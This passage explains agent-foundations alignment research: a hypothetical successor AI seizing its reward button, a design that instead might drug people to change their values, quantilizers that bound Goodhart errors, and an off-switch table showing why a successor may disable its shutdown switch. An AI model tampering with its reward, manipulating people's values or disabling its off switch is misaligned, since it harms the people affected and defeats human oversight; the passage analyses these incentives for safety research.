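Only seizing the button ensures a reward, and only doing the task ensures that the task gets done. If we specify which of these the successor wants, we can use the frame to work out its safest option. But we can't use the frame to find out which one the successor wants, or how to make it want the right one.

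Demski and Garrabrant discuss a design change by Daniel Dewey that removes this incentive. The agent uses its current estimate of what people value to evaluate the predicted results of its plans, including any plan to tamper with that estimate. It then has no reason to seize the button, since doing so wouldn't get the task done. But it still has to learn what people value, and it might prefer to change their values. For example, it could give people a drug that makes them want only the drug, which would make them very easy to satisfy.

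A partial result on Goodhart's law shows what a theory of delegation has to include. A *quantilizer* doesn't take the action that scores highest on an imperfect measure. It picks at random from the top fraction *f* of a trusted distribution over actions. If the measure's average error over that distribution is at most *c*, then the quantilizer overestimates its action by at most

$$\frac{c}{f}$$

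on average. With an average error of 0.1 and a choice from the top 1%, the bound is 10. This limits how much harm a bad measure can do, although someone still has to supply the trusted distribution and estimate *c*. The result needs both probabilities and a measure of value. Frames have neither by default, and factored sets come with a theory of probability but no values.

In his interview with Garrabrant, Filan suggested another way to make a successor safer, which is to build it to care only about the near future, such as the next ten seconds of physical time. Garrabrant replied that we can't generally tell by looking at a system whether it is optimizing for the next ten seconds or for something else. He hopes that clearer concepts of time, and of the boundary between agent and environment, will eventually help with questions like this. He also said he sometimes feels that the whole approach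 won't be useful.

Corrigibility raises the same difficulty in its simplest form. Suppose a successor can disable its own off switch.

| | person presses the switch | person doesn't press it |
|---|---|---|
| leave the switch alone | stops | keeps running |
| disable the switch | keeps running | keeps running |

If the successor commits to leaving the switch alone, this deletes the bottom row from the frame, and the person then decides whether the successor stops. This describes well what we would want from a corrigible successor. But deleting the row doesn't remove the option from the world, and almost any goal that the successor can pursue better by running gives it a reason to take that option.
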